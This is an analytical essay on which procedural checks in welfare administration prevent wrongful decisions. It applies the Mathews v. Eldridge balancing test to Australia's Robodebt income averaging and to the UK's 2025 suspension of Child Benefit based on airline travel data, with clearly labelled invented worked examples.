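# Which bureaucratic frictions were safeguards: evidence from failures of automated welfare administration

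## How a benefit decision is made, and how to tell a safeguard from waste

Welfare agencies pay money to people who meet certain legal conditions, such as a low income, a disability or a child at home. They also check whether people still meet those conditions, demand money back when they think they have overpaid, and stop payments to people who they think no longer qualify. Caseworkers used to do most of this by hand. Since the 2000s governments have handed more of it to computer systems and call centres, partly to save on staff and partly to catch fraud and error sooner. Several of these projects ended up penalising or turning away large numbers of people who had a right to the money:

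- Australia, 2015–2019: under the Robodebt scheme the government raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their yearly income.
- Michigan, United States, 2013–2015: using a computer system called MiDAS, the state accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, mostly in error.
- The Netherlands, roughly 2005–2019: the tax authority made parents repay whole years of childcare benefit, often over small mistakes in paperwork.
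- United Kingdom, 2025: the tax authority stopped Child Benefit for families whose travel records suggested, often wrongly, that they had left the country.
- Indiana, United States, 2006–2009: the state moved welfare cases from local caseworkers to call centres and refused many applicants over missing documents.
- Missouri, United States, early 2020s: applicants for food aid could not get through to a call centre for an interview that the state required.

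In most of these cases, officials had removed steps that looked like delay or expense. A friction is any step that adds time, effort or cost to a decision, for the agency or the claimant. Some frictions are useless. The public administration scholar Barry Bozeman defined red tape as rules that impose a burden without serving their purpose, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) traces most empirical work on the subject to that definition. But according to the publisher's summary of Kaufman's *Red Tape*, one person's red tape is another person's protection. A phone call in which a caseworker goes over the figures takes the same half hour whether or not it ever catches a mistake, so nobody can tell from the time alone whether the call is a safeguard or waste.

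A friction is a safeguard if removing it leads to more wrongful adverse decisions, or to fewer of them being discovered. An adverse decision refuses, cuts, suspends or ends a benefit, or imposes a debt or penalty. It is wrongful if the person was entitled to the money or did not owe the debt.

### One case, from the first form to the courts

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gives an unusually complete account of an ordinary benefit decision. George Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire. He filled it in, wrote that he was no better, and named the doctors who had treated him. The claimant does most of the work at this stage, the claim or record, and some programmes require a lot of it. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou,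 2026) reports that American food-aid recipients must renew every 6 to 12 months, with an interview each time.

The next step is the flag, which is whatever makes an agency suspect that a payment is wrong. Eldridge's came from a periodic review. Today flags often come from data matching, the comparison of records from two bodies to find people whose details disagree. Once the software is running, producing a flag takes little work, and the claimant may not know that one exists. The friction at this step, if there is any, is that a person looks into the flag before the agency acts on it. In the late 1960s, New York City required caseworkers who doubted someone's eligibility to discuss their doubts with that person first, under the procedure at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

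Then someone has to gather evidence. In Eldridge's case the agency did this, obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and it could have arranged an independent examination if two medical sources had conflicted. The law still put the burden of proof on Eldridge, so he had to show that he remained disabled and would lose if the evidence was missing. Agencies can save a great deal of effort by relying on that rule, because a claimant who cannot find an old document then loses even though nobody has shown whether they qualify.

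A doctor and a lay assessor made the decision as a team, and an examiner at the federal Social Security Administration checked their conclusion. Human review here means examination by a person who can see the evidence and change the outcome. The federal examiner did not quite meet this definition, because if he thought Eldridge was still disabled, he could only send the file back, and the state agency was free to reach the same decision again.

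Before its decision became final, the agency wrote to Eldridge that it believed his disability had ended in May, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. Notice and reply take some weeks, during which the agency goes on paying benefits. The claimant has to write a letter or perhaps make another trip to the doctor.

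The letter did not persuade the Social Security Administration, which told Eldridge in July that his payments would stop after that month. (In an overpayment case, the agency starts collecting at this point, for instance by deducting money from later benefits.) After the cut-off, the cost of the agency's delays shifts from the government to the claimant.

The appeal was slow. Eldridge could ask the state agency to reconsider, then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to an appeals council and finally to court. If he won, he would get back pay. But the hearing stage alone took 10 to 11 months, so someone who appealed that far waited more than a year after the last payment. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that, according to the lawyers at oral argument, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession during his own wait, and the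 whole family slept in one bed.

Eldridge skipped the appeals and sued, which brought in outside oversight. Courts, auditors, ombudsmen and legislators all provide such oversight, mostly at public expense, though a lawsuit also needs a claimant with the stamina to bring it. Overseers can miss much if they measure the wrong thing. Daw and colleagues point out that federal officials check random samples of food-aid files for payment errors but do not focus on eligible households that never managed to finish an application.

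### Administrative burden

Researchers study the frictions that claimants face in dealing with an agency under the name "administrative burden". Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and hours on hold. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy that claimants experience in the process.

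These burdens keep eligible people out. Herd and Moynihan report that nearly everyone eligible for Social Security pensions or Medicare received them, compared with about 65 percent for food aid and 30 to 60 percent for unemployment insurance. The figures are old, and burden cannot explain the whole gap, because the programmes also differ in how much they pay and how people regard claimants. Missouri provides a more direct measure, since nearly half of its food-aid refusals were procedural denials, in which the applicant had missed a step such as the interview and the agency had not found them ineligible. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) argues that the people with the least money and the greatest need may find the steps hardest, so a burden does not even screen out those who need the benefit least.

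One of their remedies is to move the burden from the person to the state, for example by having officials look up citizenship in a government database so that people don't have to find a birth certificate. This is a good idea, but a very similar technique went wrong in several of the failures above. An agency can use the same database match to spare an eligible person some paperwork or to stop their payment. Whether the technique does harm depends on what the agency does when the records disagree.

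### What American law required before payments stopped

Due process is the legal duty to give a person notice, reasons and a fair chance to answer, before or after taking something from them. The American cases are useful in other countries because the judges had to explain which steps mattered and why.

By the time *Goldberg* reached the Supreme Court, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice, written reasons and a review on paper by a senior official. Recipients could appear in person only after the money had stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Before ending welfare, a state had to provide:

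- timely notice with detailed reasons
- a chance to present evidence and arguments orally and to confront adverse witnesses
- permission to bring a lawyer, though not a free one
- an impartial decision-maker who had played no part in the original determination
- a decision that rested only on the rules and on the evidence from the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

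The main argument against cutting off aid during a dispute was that it could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that a person busy finding food is in a bad position to fight an agency. The city replied, reasonably, that most people accept a termination without challenge, so stopping payment first avoids many hearings, and that it rarely recovers money paid to ineligible people during a dispute. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, objected that the government would have to keep paying outright frauds until it held a hearing. The majority accepted that the expense was real, but thought that prompt hearings would limit it and that the risk to eligible people outweighed what remained.

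Six years later Eldridge asked for the same kind of hearing and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court said that courts should weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of those safeguards. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the majority expected a worker whose benefits were wrongly ended to be in less desperate need than a welfare recipient. The decision to end benefits depended mostly on medical findings, which doctors can communicate well in writing. Eldridge had also already received reasons, access to the evidence through a representative, and a chance to reply. The majority added that spending on extra procedure may leave less money for deserving claimants, since welfare budgets are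 limited.

The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. When claimants appealed reconsidered decisions, 58.6 percent of those decisions were reversed. Of all denials, 12.2 percent were reversed, or 3.3 percent excluding reversals at reconsideration, which came fairly quickly. The majority gave these numbers limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. That is fair, but appeals also miss errors. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied this disability programme and, according to Daw and colleagues, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. A low reversal rate may therefore mean that an agency is accurate or that people have given up on appealing.

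The balance can also change after a court has ruled. *Adaptable Due Process*, an article by Jason Parkin, argues that once agencies cut people off welfare through automated determinations that are hard to challenge, and legal aid shrinks, the old procedures protect people less and courts may need to weigh the factors again.

### The test

The *Mathews* factors translate fairly directly into a test for any single check. A check is worth keeping when

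N × H > C + D + E

and no cheaper step prevents the same errors. N is the number of wrongful adverse decisions that the check prevents in a year and H is the average harm of each. C is the running cost, D is the harm from delay, and E is the harm to eligible people whom the check deters. If a check also stops payments to ineligible people, that saving comes off C.

In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Posner (1997) used this kind of calculation to decide whether police officers had to attend hearings over the parking tickets they wrote. He estimated that attendance would take 134,000 police hours a year, equivalent to 67 full-time officers. He supposed that it would cut the rate of wrong findings from 5 to 2.5 percent, and at an average fine of $55 that reduction was worth $1.38 per innocent driver. He concluded that the officers did not have to attend. But he called the city's appeal route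 illusory, since it cost $200 to use against a fine of at most $100. In the formula, a check that nobody can afford to use has an N of about zero.

Suppose a benefit agency flags 100,000 people a year for overpayment, and 8,000 of them owe nothing. The check is a phone call from a caseworker before the agency sends any debt notice. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | Invented figures | Per year |
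|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented × harm (N × H) | 4,800 wrongful debts × $1,500 | $7.2 million |
| Running cost (C) | 100,000 calls × $25 | $2.5 million |
| Delay (D) | genuine debts go out three weeks later | $0.4 million |
| Deterrence (E) | 500 eligible people miss the call and drop out × $2,000 | $1.0 million |

On its own, the call looks worth keeping, because it prevents $7.2 million of harm and costs $3.9 million. Suppose, though, that a simple software rule, which discards any flag where the names or birth dates disagree, would prevent 4,000 of the same 4,800 errors for $200,000. With that rule in place, the call prevents only 800 errors, worth $1.2 million, and still costs close to $3.9 million, so the agency should adopt the rule and drop the call. But if a wrongful debt does an average of $5,000 of harm instead of $1,500, the call roughly breaks even after the rule is adopted.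 The decision depends mostly on H, the average harm per wrongful debt, which is the number agencies are least likely to have measured.

There are good objections to deciding by arithmetic which checks to keep. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), Mashaw complained that the *Mathews* factors put technique ahead of the question of what values due process is supposed to serve. Frank Pasquale's chapter *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that courts applying *Mathews* have often ignored how abbreviated procedures affect people's dignity. Pasquale thinks that in all but trivial cases people are owed a chance to explain themselves, a human decision-maker, an explanation and an appeal, even if some calculation shows that they would be better off without them. The formula can identify checks that prevent enough harm to justify keeping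 them, but a government might still owe people a check that fails this test.

The size of E also raises a question of values, because many requirements screen out both eligible and ineligible people. In a pilot survey reported in *Optimal Sludge* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020), a large majority would let some ineligible people receive benefits if that was necessary to reach eligible ones, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high.

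### What the failures can prove

None of the failures was a randomised trial, in which a government would keep a check for one random group of claimants, drop it for another and compare the results. Most of the evidence compares the periods before and after a change, and agencies tend to change several things at once. For example, an agency might install new software, lay off reviewers, investigate ten times as many people and halve the time they have to answer, after which wrongful debts rise from 1,000 a year to 20,000. The extra investigations alone would raise the total to 10,000, even if accuracy stayed the same. The other 10,000 could come from the software, the loss of reviewers or the shorter deadline, and nobody could tell which from the totals.

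Individual files help with this because an investigator can often see where someone with the evidence in hand would have stopped. The evidence is stronger if the agency later restores only one step and errors fall. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, uses the tracing method on six American systems and concludes that the most important factor is whether the state or the recipient bears the consequences of a false accusation. He also finds that bad configurations are hard to undo. Switching MiDAS on took one administrative decision, while reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Tracing can show how a failure happened but not how common such failures are, and Dedyaev does not offer his six cases as a representative sample.

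The famous cases are not representative either. They became famous because someone eventually found the errors, so they exclude failures that nobody noticed. They also exclude the times an agency removed a step and nothing bad happened, since nobody holds an inquiry into those. A reader who knew only the scandals would overestimate how often removing a friction does harm.

The evidence is better on the claimant's side because researchers have run field experiments there. Daw and colleagues cite one in Los Angeles, where letting food-aid applicants phone in for their interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6 percent. In another, in Boulder County, Colorado, people reminded by text about flexible interviews were 10 percent more likely to complete one than people reminded by post.

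## Proving a debt before claiming it: income averaging in Australia

Before a state agency ended George Eldridge's disability benefit, it obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government raised most debts without collecting comparable evidence. It took a yearly income figure from the tax office and left the supposed debtor to find evidence that they did not owe the money.

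The scheme applied to people who earned wages and drew a benefit in the same year. Centrelink, the federal benefits office, pays students, job seekers and some parents every fortnight. They report what they earned in that fortnight, and earnings above a certain amount reduce the payment. Employers also report wages to the tax office, but as a total, and they can give the whole financial year, July to June, as the dates of employment. The government therefore had two records of the same wages that it could not compare directly.

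### The check that officers used to make

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints most of the overview in which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, compared the scheme with earlier practice. Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had matched its files against tax records for years. It used the results to pick about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

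A compliance officer then looked through each file for an explanation and asked the recipient whether they could easily reconcile the figures. If they could not, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay details. The department could raise a debt only after these steps. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income over a longer period, but in limited circumstances, and often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

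All this took staff time and bothered employers. By 2015 the department had found 866,857 discrepancies for three financial years, and at the old pace officers would have needed more than 40 years to process them. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly by pursuing these cases, and it could not do that if an officer had to review each one.

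### What the department did instead

The method changed in detail over four years, but it mostly went like this:

1. The department compared each person's yearly pay, as reported by employers, with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. Where the figures differed, it wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, so that people would have to use the website.
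3. If the person did not reply, confirmed the employer's figure or failed to explain the difference, the department divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period that the employer had given.
4. It treated this average as the person's real income in each fortnight, recalculated the benefit and claimed back the difference. According to Victoria Legal Aid, it also added a 10 percent penalty to about 72 percent of debts in the first version of the scheme.
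5. It collected the money by cutting current benefits, arranging repayments, sending in debt collectors or seizing tax refunds.

The Commission counted five departures from the earlier practice:

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of income | Pay details confirmed with the recipient or employer | Tax-office total that neither had confirmed |
| Who had to resolve a discrepancy | The compliance officer | The recipient |
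| Use of averaging | Limited cases, often by agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepted other information |
| Staff involvement | An officer on each file | As little as possible |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years together, going back about five |

It regarded the reliance on unconfirmed tax data as the major one. The others made that reliance more dangerous because they removed most of the chances for somebody to notice that the figure was wrong.

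### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a student works from July to December, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. For the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, she studies, earns nothing and claims a benefit. Under the rules invented for this example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$400. Her employer has reported that she earned A$26,000 and was employed for the whole financial year.

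| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | A$500 − 50% × (A$1,000 − A$400) = A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$300 |

The false debt is A$300 × 13 = A$3,900, or A$4,290 with the penalty. An officer with the employer's fortnightly pay records would have seen 13 payments of A$2,000 and then none, entered zero income for every fortnight on benefit, found that A$500 was the right payment each time and closed the file with no debt.

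An accurate end date would also have cleared this student, because the department would have spread the A$26,000 over the first 13 fortnights only. But accurate dates don't help a casual worker whose pay varies between fortnights. Suppose a man stays on the same benefit all year, works one fortnight in every three and earns A$4,200 each time. He is due nothing for the fortnight he works and A$500 for each of the other two, or A$1,000 in total. His average income is A$1,400 a fortnight, just enough to reduce the benefit to zero in all three. He therefore appears to owe A$1,000, even if he reported all his income on time.

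Averaging can also miss real debts. Someone who earns an unreported A$800 every second fortnight is overpaid A$200 in each of those fortnights. Averaged out, the income is A$400 a fortnight, which is low enough for the rules to ignore, so the calculation shows no debt. *Artificial Administration in Action*, a post on an administrative law blog, cites the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that Centrelink introduced the online system without first modelling how many debts would be calculated too high and how many too low.

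Income averaging was unreliable because few recipients earned steady wages. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, reports that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5 percent for unemployed people and older students, and 5 to 10 percent for parents. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 percent had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. An averaged figure was therefore wrong in at least some fortnights for almost everyone with earnings, though often not by enough to create a large debt.

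### Deanna Amato's A$1.48

Deanna Amato's real case closely resembled the student example. She worked full-time at a Melbourne café in the second half of 2011, then went back to university and claimed Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or older. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides accepted in her later lawsuit, gives the whole history.

In September 2017 the department wrote to Amato about her income in 2011–12, using an address she had left three years earlier. It kept writing to that address even after the post office returned a second letter. By this time the department had brought some staff back into the process. On the morning of February 27, 2018, a compliance officer ran a provisional calculation, then rang Amato and left a message when she did not answer. An officer rang again the next morning and left another message. Less than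 an hour later, an officer decided that she owed A$2,924.28.

The officer had divided Amato's A$24,811 of pay by the 366 days of the financial year and multiplied by 14, to get A$949.05 a fortnight. The department already had Amato's reports of her earnings for each fortnight. The instructions allowed the officer to use the averaged tax figure, but not these reports unless Amato verified them in conversation.

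With a penalty, the demand came to A$3,215.38. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund, A$1,709.87, and she learned about it from her accountant the following January. When she rang, an officer checked the debt, noticed that the department had counted a fortnight for which it had not paid her, and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42 without changing the averaging.

Amato sued in June 2019. The next month the department used its legal powers to request records from her employer and her bank, and the employer replied within a week. The new calculation showed an overpayment of A$1.48, which the department waived. It also showed that the department had underpaid her by more than A$480. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the department did not mention the underpayment when it told her the result.

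This is a single case, and the lawyers who brought it as a test case presumably wanted a clear one. But it separates two steps that usually change together: involving staff and obtaining the employer's records. Compliance officers examined the file, telephoned Amato and later reviewed the calculation, but none of this removed the false debt. It disappeared once the department had the employer's records. The officers who handled the debt before then did not really provide human review, because they could see the evidence that contradicted the average but had instructions not to use it.

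### Why an average did not meet the legal test

As Victoria Legal Aid set out in Amato's submissions, a person's Austudy under the Social Security Act 1991 depended on their income in each fortnight, and income counted in the fortnight in which the person first earned, derived or received it. An overpayment became a debt only if the person had not been entitled to the money. To establish a debt, the department therefore had to show how much the person had earned in particular fortnights.

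A yearly total cannot show what a person earned each fortnight without further evidence. A$26,000 could be 26 equal payments, 13 larger ones or a single lump sum, and each pattern gives a different entitlement. The fortnightly rule was meant to support people when they lacked money, so that a student who earned good wages before Christmas and nothing afterwards would get help once the wages stopped.

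The department's best legal argument was that it averaged only as a last resort, after giving the recipient a chance to supply better information. A government lawyer endorsed this view in 2017, though the Commission noted that the advice cited no statute or case. Amato's lawyers replied that the Act allowed officials to spread income over longer periods in certain named situations, which did not include hers. They also pointed out that the Act gave the department ample power to obtain the real figures. The department had not yet written to the employer, so it is hard to call averaging a last resort.

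In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over the same period. In November, about a week before the hearing, the government conceded Amato's case, including that the penalty and the seizure of the tax refund were illegal, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

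In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) later made a declaration covering the hundreds of thousands of people in a class action. Under it, a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data and the government had neither evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate nor other support for its assumption. This still allows some averaging. If a contract shows that somebody earned the same wage all year, dividing the yearly total by 26 is a sensible way to find their fortnightly income.

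Even with good pay records, it may be legally unclear which fortnight a payment belongs to. The Department of Social Services' *Update Secretary's public statement income apportionment* describes a separate dispute over the words "first earned, derived or received", which an appeal court settled in the department's favour only in July 2025. That dispute was about how to apply the fortnightly rule, whereas Robodebt's officials had mostly ignored the rule.

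Government lawyers questioned averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and another misled the Ombudsman.

### The onus of proof when the payslips are gone

The onus of proof is the same as the burden of proof that Eldridge carried, and whoever has it loses when the evidence is missing. Before Robodebt, an officer who could not reconcile a discrepancy had to get better figures from the employer. Robodebt required the recipient to find them, and the government raised a debt against recipients who did not answer its letter.

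Asking a claimant for proof can be reasonable, since people usually know their own work history better than an agency does. But Eldridge had to prove something about his present condition, whereas Robodebt recipients had already reported their income at the time. Centrelink had used those reports to set their payments, and the department asked them to prove the same income again years later.

Many recipients could not document their past earnings. When the scheme began, the department told people on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. The first letters concerned income going back to July 2010, and Amato learned of her debt more than seven years after she earned her 2011 wages. According to the Commission, some employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. Some recipients did not want to approach a former boss they had fallen out with, or to reveal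 that they had been on benefits.

Moving the burden of proof to recipients gave the search for evidence to the side less able to do it, because the department could legally compel an employer to answer, while a former waitress could only ask. The change saved the department work, but recipients had to do much of it unpaid, and where they could not, nobody did it.

In 2016 Parliament also removed an effective six-year limit on court action to recover such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring it, arguing that benefit recipients should be on the same footing as other debtors. It also recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it.

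### The pilot's warning and the final bill

The department piloted the method in 2015, with staff doing manually what the website would later do. Only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. The Commission called the pilot's results alarming in a passage included in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The results implied that the department would have to average income in about 60 percent of the planned interventions, or about 520,000 cases under the original plan, and that the resulting debts would probably be inaccurate.

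The Commission inferred this from the use of averaging rather than from recalculating the pilot's debts against real payslips. The inference seems sound, given how few recipients had stable earnings. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online process, a worse result than the pilot had suggested.

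In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and the following year it promised refunds. It repaid about A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Murphy gave slightly different figures of at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of which the government had recovered about A$751 million. The write-off was about as large as the savings the government had originally expected from the whole package.

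A 2021 settlement added A$112 million. After the Royal Commission published documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, the claimants argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million already paid. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation, including claims by close relatives where a debt materially contributed to someone's death. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, and the last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government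 of more than A$2.4 billion.

### "They could have corrected it online"

Officials defended the scheme by saying that recipients could correct the figure before the department used it. People who still had their payslips and could manage the website did have that chance, and some cleared themselves. But many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, and former recipients like Amato had no duty to update their address.

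Some people who did log in made their situation worse by answering honestly. When the department asked them to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned, they recognised their yearly pay and confirmed it. The department did not warn them that it would then spread that amount over fortnights in which they had not worked. The Commission also found that the website sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same wages twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. The department had not tested the screens on users before launch.

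The defence does raise the difficult question of what an agency should do when somebody does not reply. If silence always ended the matter, people who had been overpaid could keep the money by ignoring the letters. The earlier practice was to ask the employer, an expense the scheme's planners were trying to avoid. But the court's totals come to about A$4,100 for each person with an averaged debt. If an employer request costs A$200, an invented and probably high figure, the requests pay for themselves when about one in 20 prevents a false debt of average size. This calculation leaves out distress, penalties and the expense of refunding people later.

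### "Some of them really did owe money"

Casual workers found it hard to report their earnings correctly because their pay periods often did not line up with Centrelink's fortnights. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the class had about 648,000 members. Around 202,000 of them had provided payslips, bank statements or other information that the department used to work out their debts. The government did not have to refund those debts, and the judge thought that claims over them would probably fail.

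Some of the 433,000 people with averaged debts must have owed something. The government cancelled those debts because it had no lawful basis for them, without working out what each person really owed. The refunds therefore measure how many debts the government had failed to prove, and nobody knows how many of those people owed nothing. So Robodebt is weaker evidence about the number of incorrect debts than its totals suggest, though the pay data and the arithmetic leave little doubt that the number was very large.

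Real overpayments are a good reason to match records and investigate discrepancies, but they do not justify skipping the employer's records, which would have proved the genuine debts as well as clearing the false ones. There was also probably less extra money to recover than officials hoped. The Commission thought the roughly 20,000 reviews already done for each year had probably found most of the overpaid money, because officers had started with the largest discrepancies. It could not say how many of the debts Robodebt recovered turned out, when checked against payslips, to be too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

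## Checking one record against another: UK Child Benefit in 2025

The Australian government changed so many steps at once that nobody can say how many false debts came from each change. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, came closer to running an experiment. In 2024 it matched a random sample of Child Benefit claimants against airline records, and its staff looked for signs of a job in Britain before they contacted anyone. In 2025 it ran a much larger version of the match and left that check until the end, but within three months it had to bring the check back.

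About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which is worth £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each other child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. Once HMRC has approved a claim, it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying for years after a parent emigrates without telling HMRC. HMRC originally thought it lost £10 million to £30 million a year this way, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

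### What airline records leave out

Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, before each flight. The Home Office compared these details with HMRC's list of claimants and picked out people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more, typically because it had a record of a flight out but not of a return flight.

This is a reasonable way to find people worth asking about, but it cannot show where somebody lives. The data include people who booked a flight and never took it. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its arrival records are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. Because the match covered only flights, anyone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. People from Northern Ireland also seemed never to have returned if they flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin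 and drove home across the border.

*'Deeply troubling'*, one of a series by The Detail, the news site that exposed these errors with the Guardian, describes a woman who lost her payments over a flight she missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis. HMRC also decided that Tina Pearson, a single mother in Yorkshire, had moved to Spain, although she had never been there and had no passport.

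The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not settle anyone's residence and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

### The payroll check in the pilot

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office 200,000 randomly chosen records and got back 4,262 matches. Staff dropped 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant's death. Experienced compliance officers then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They looked for signs that the claimant had kept working in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This took some judgement, because a person living abroad can still show up in PAYE if they draw a company pension, direct a British company or work for an international employer.

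The officers cleared 527 people, or 12 percent of the original matches. HMRC never wrote to them or interrupted their payments. It opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their benefit immediately and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. If they did not reply, it ended the benefit.

The payroll check was a friction that took unusually little effort. HMRC already had the pay details, whereas in Australia an officer had to ask an employer for them. Claimants did not have to fill in a form or even know about the check, so it could not deter anyone eligible.

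Officials have quoted several success rates for the pilot. They differ in when somebody counted and what they divided by:

| Share ineligible | Calculation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 75% | 2,723 of 3,656 | Enquiries, early count |
| 61% | 2,245 of 3,656 | Enquiries, later count |
| 54% | 2,245 of 4,183 | Enquiries plus the 527 people cleared from payroll records |

The highest figure, 933 eligible people, comes from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's answer to Parliament. By April 2026 that number had grown to 1,411. Appeals probably explain most of the growth, since *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* (The Detail) reports that appeals overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's ineligible findings.

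HMRC considered the pilot a success because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time. But 39 percent of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible, even though experienced staff had checked payroll records first.

### Suspending first and checking later

In the rollout that began in August 2025, HMRC planned to check payroll records only when deciding whether to end someone's benefit. It still suspended payments at the start, so an employed parent now lost the money before anyone checked for a job in those records. HMRC opened a few hundred new enquiries a week in August and 5,240 in the week of October 20. By the time it stopped, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

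Staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment by hand, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making. The manual work made little difference to employed claimants, because staff suspended their payments without checking the evidence that could have cleared them.

At the end of October, HMRC began a simplified payroll check on everyone whose payments it had suspended. The table below shows the outcomes as of April 2026, and its last row is calculated from the others.

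| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared from payroll records | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible share of people suspended | 39% | 59% |

Moving the payroll check cannot have caused the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because the National Audit Office deliberately counted people cleared from payroll records in both columns. It did cause part of the rise in the last row, from 39 to 59 percent.

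If HMRC had run the simplified check first, it would have left 5,327 families alone. If it had run the pilot's stricter version and cleared people at the pilot's rate, it would have spared about 3,000. So the move accounts for somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of the roughly 14,000 wrongful suspensions. (The number is a little soft, since HMRC told The Detail that it could not completely separate the cases it had confirmed through PAYE from those it had confirmed with claimants' evidence.)

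The PAYE check was clearly a safeguard, but a partial one, because HMRC would still have suspended about 8,800 eligible families with it in place. According to The Detail, most of the cases involve people who are self-employed or on benefits, who can't be cleared using PAYE records. The National Audit Office's press summary gives a figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning. This seems to leave out the people cleared from payroll records, although they lost their payments too.

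HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave newer totals in a letter to Parliament. By July 27, 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible, and about 100 cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible.

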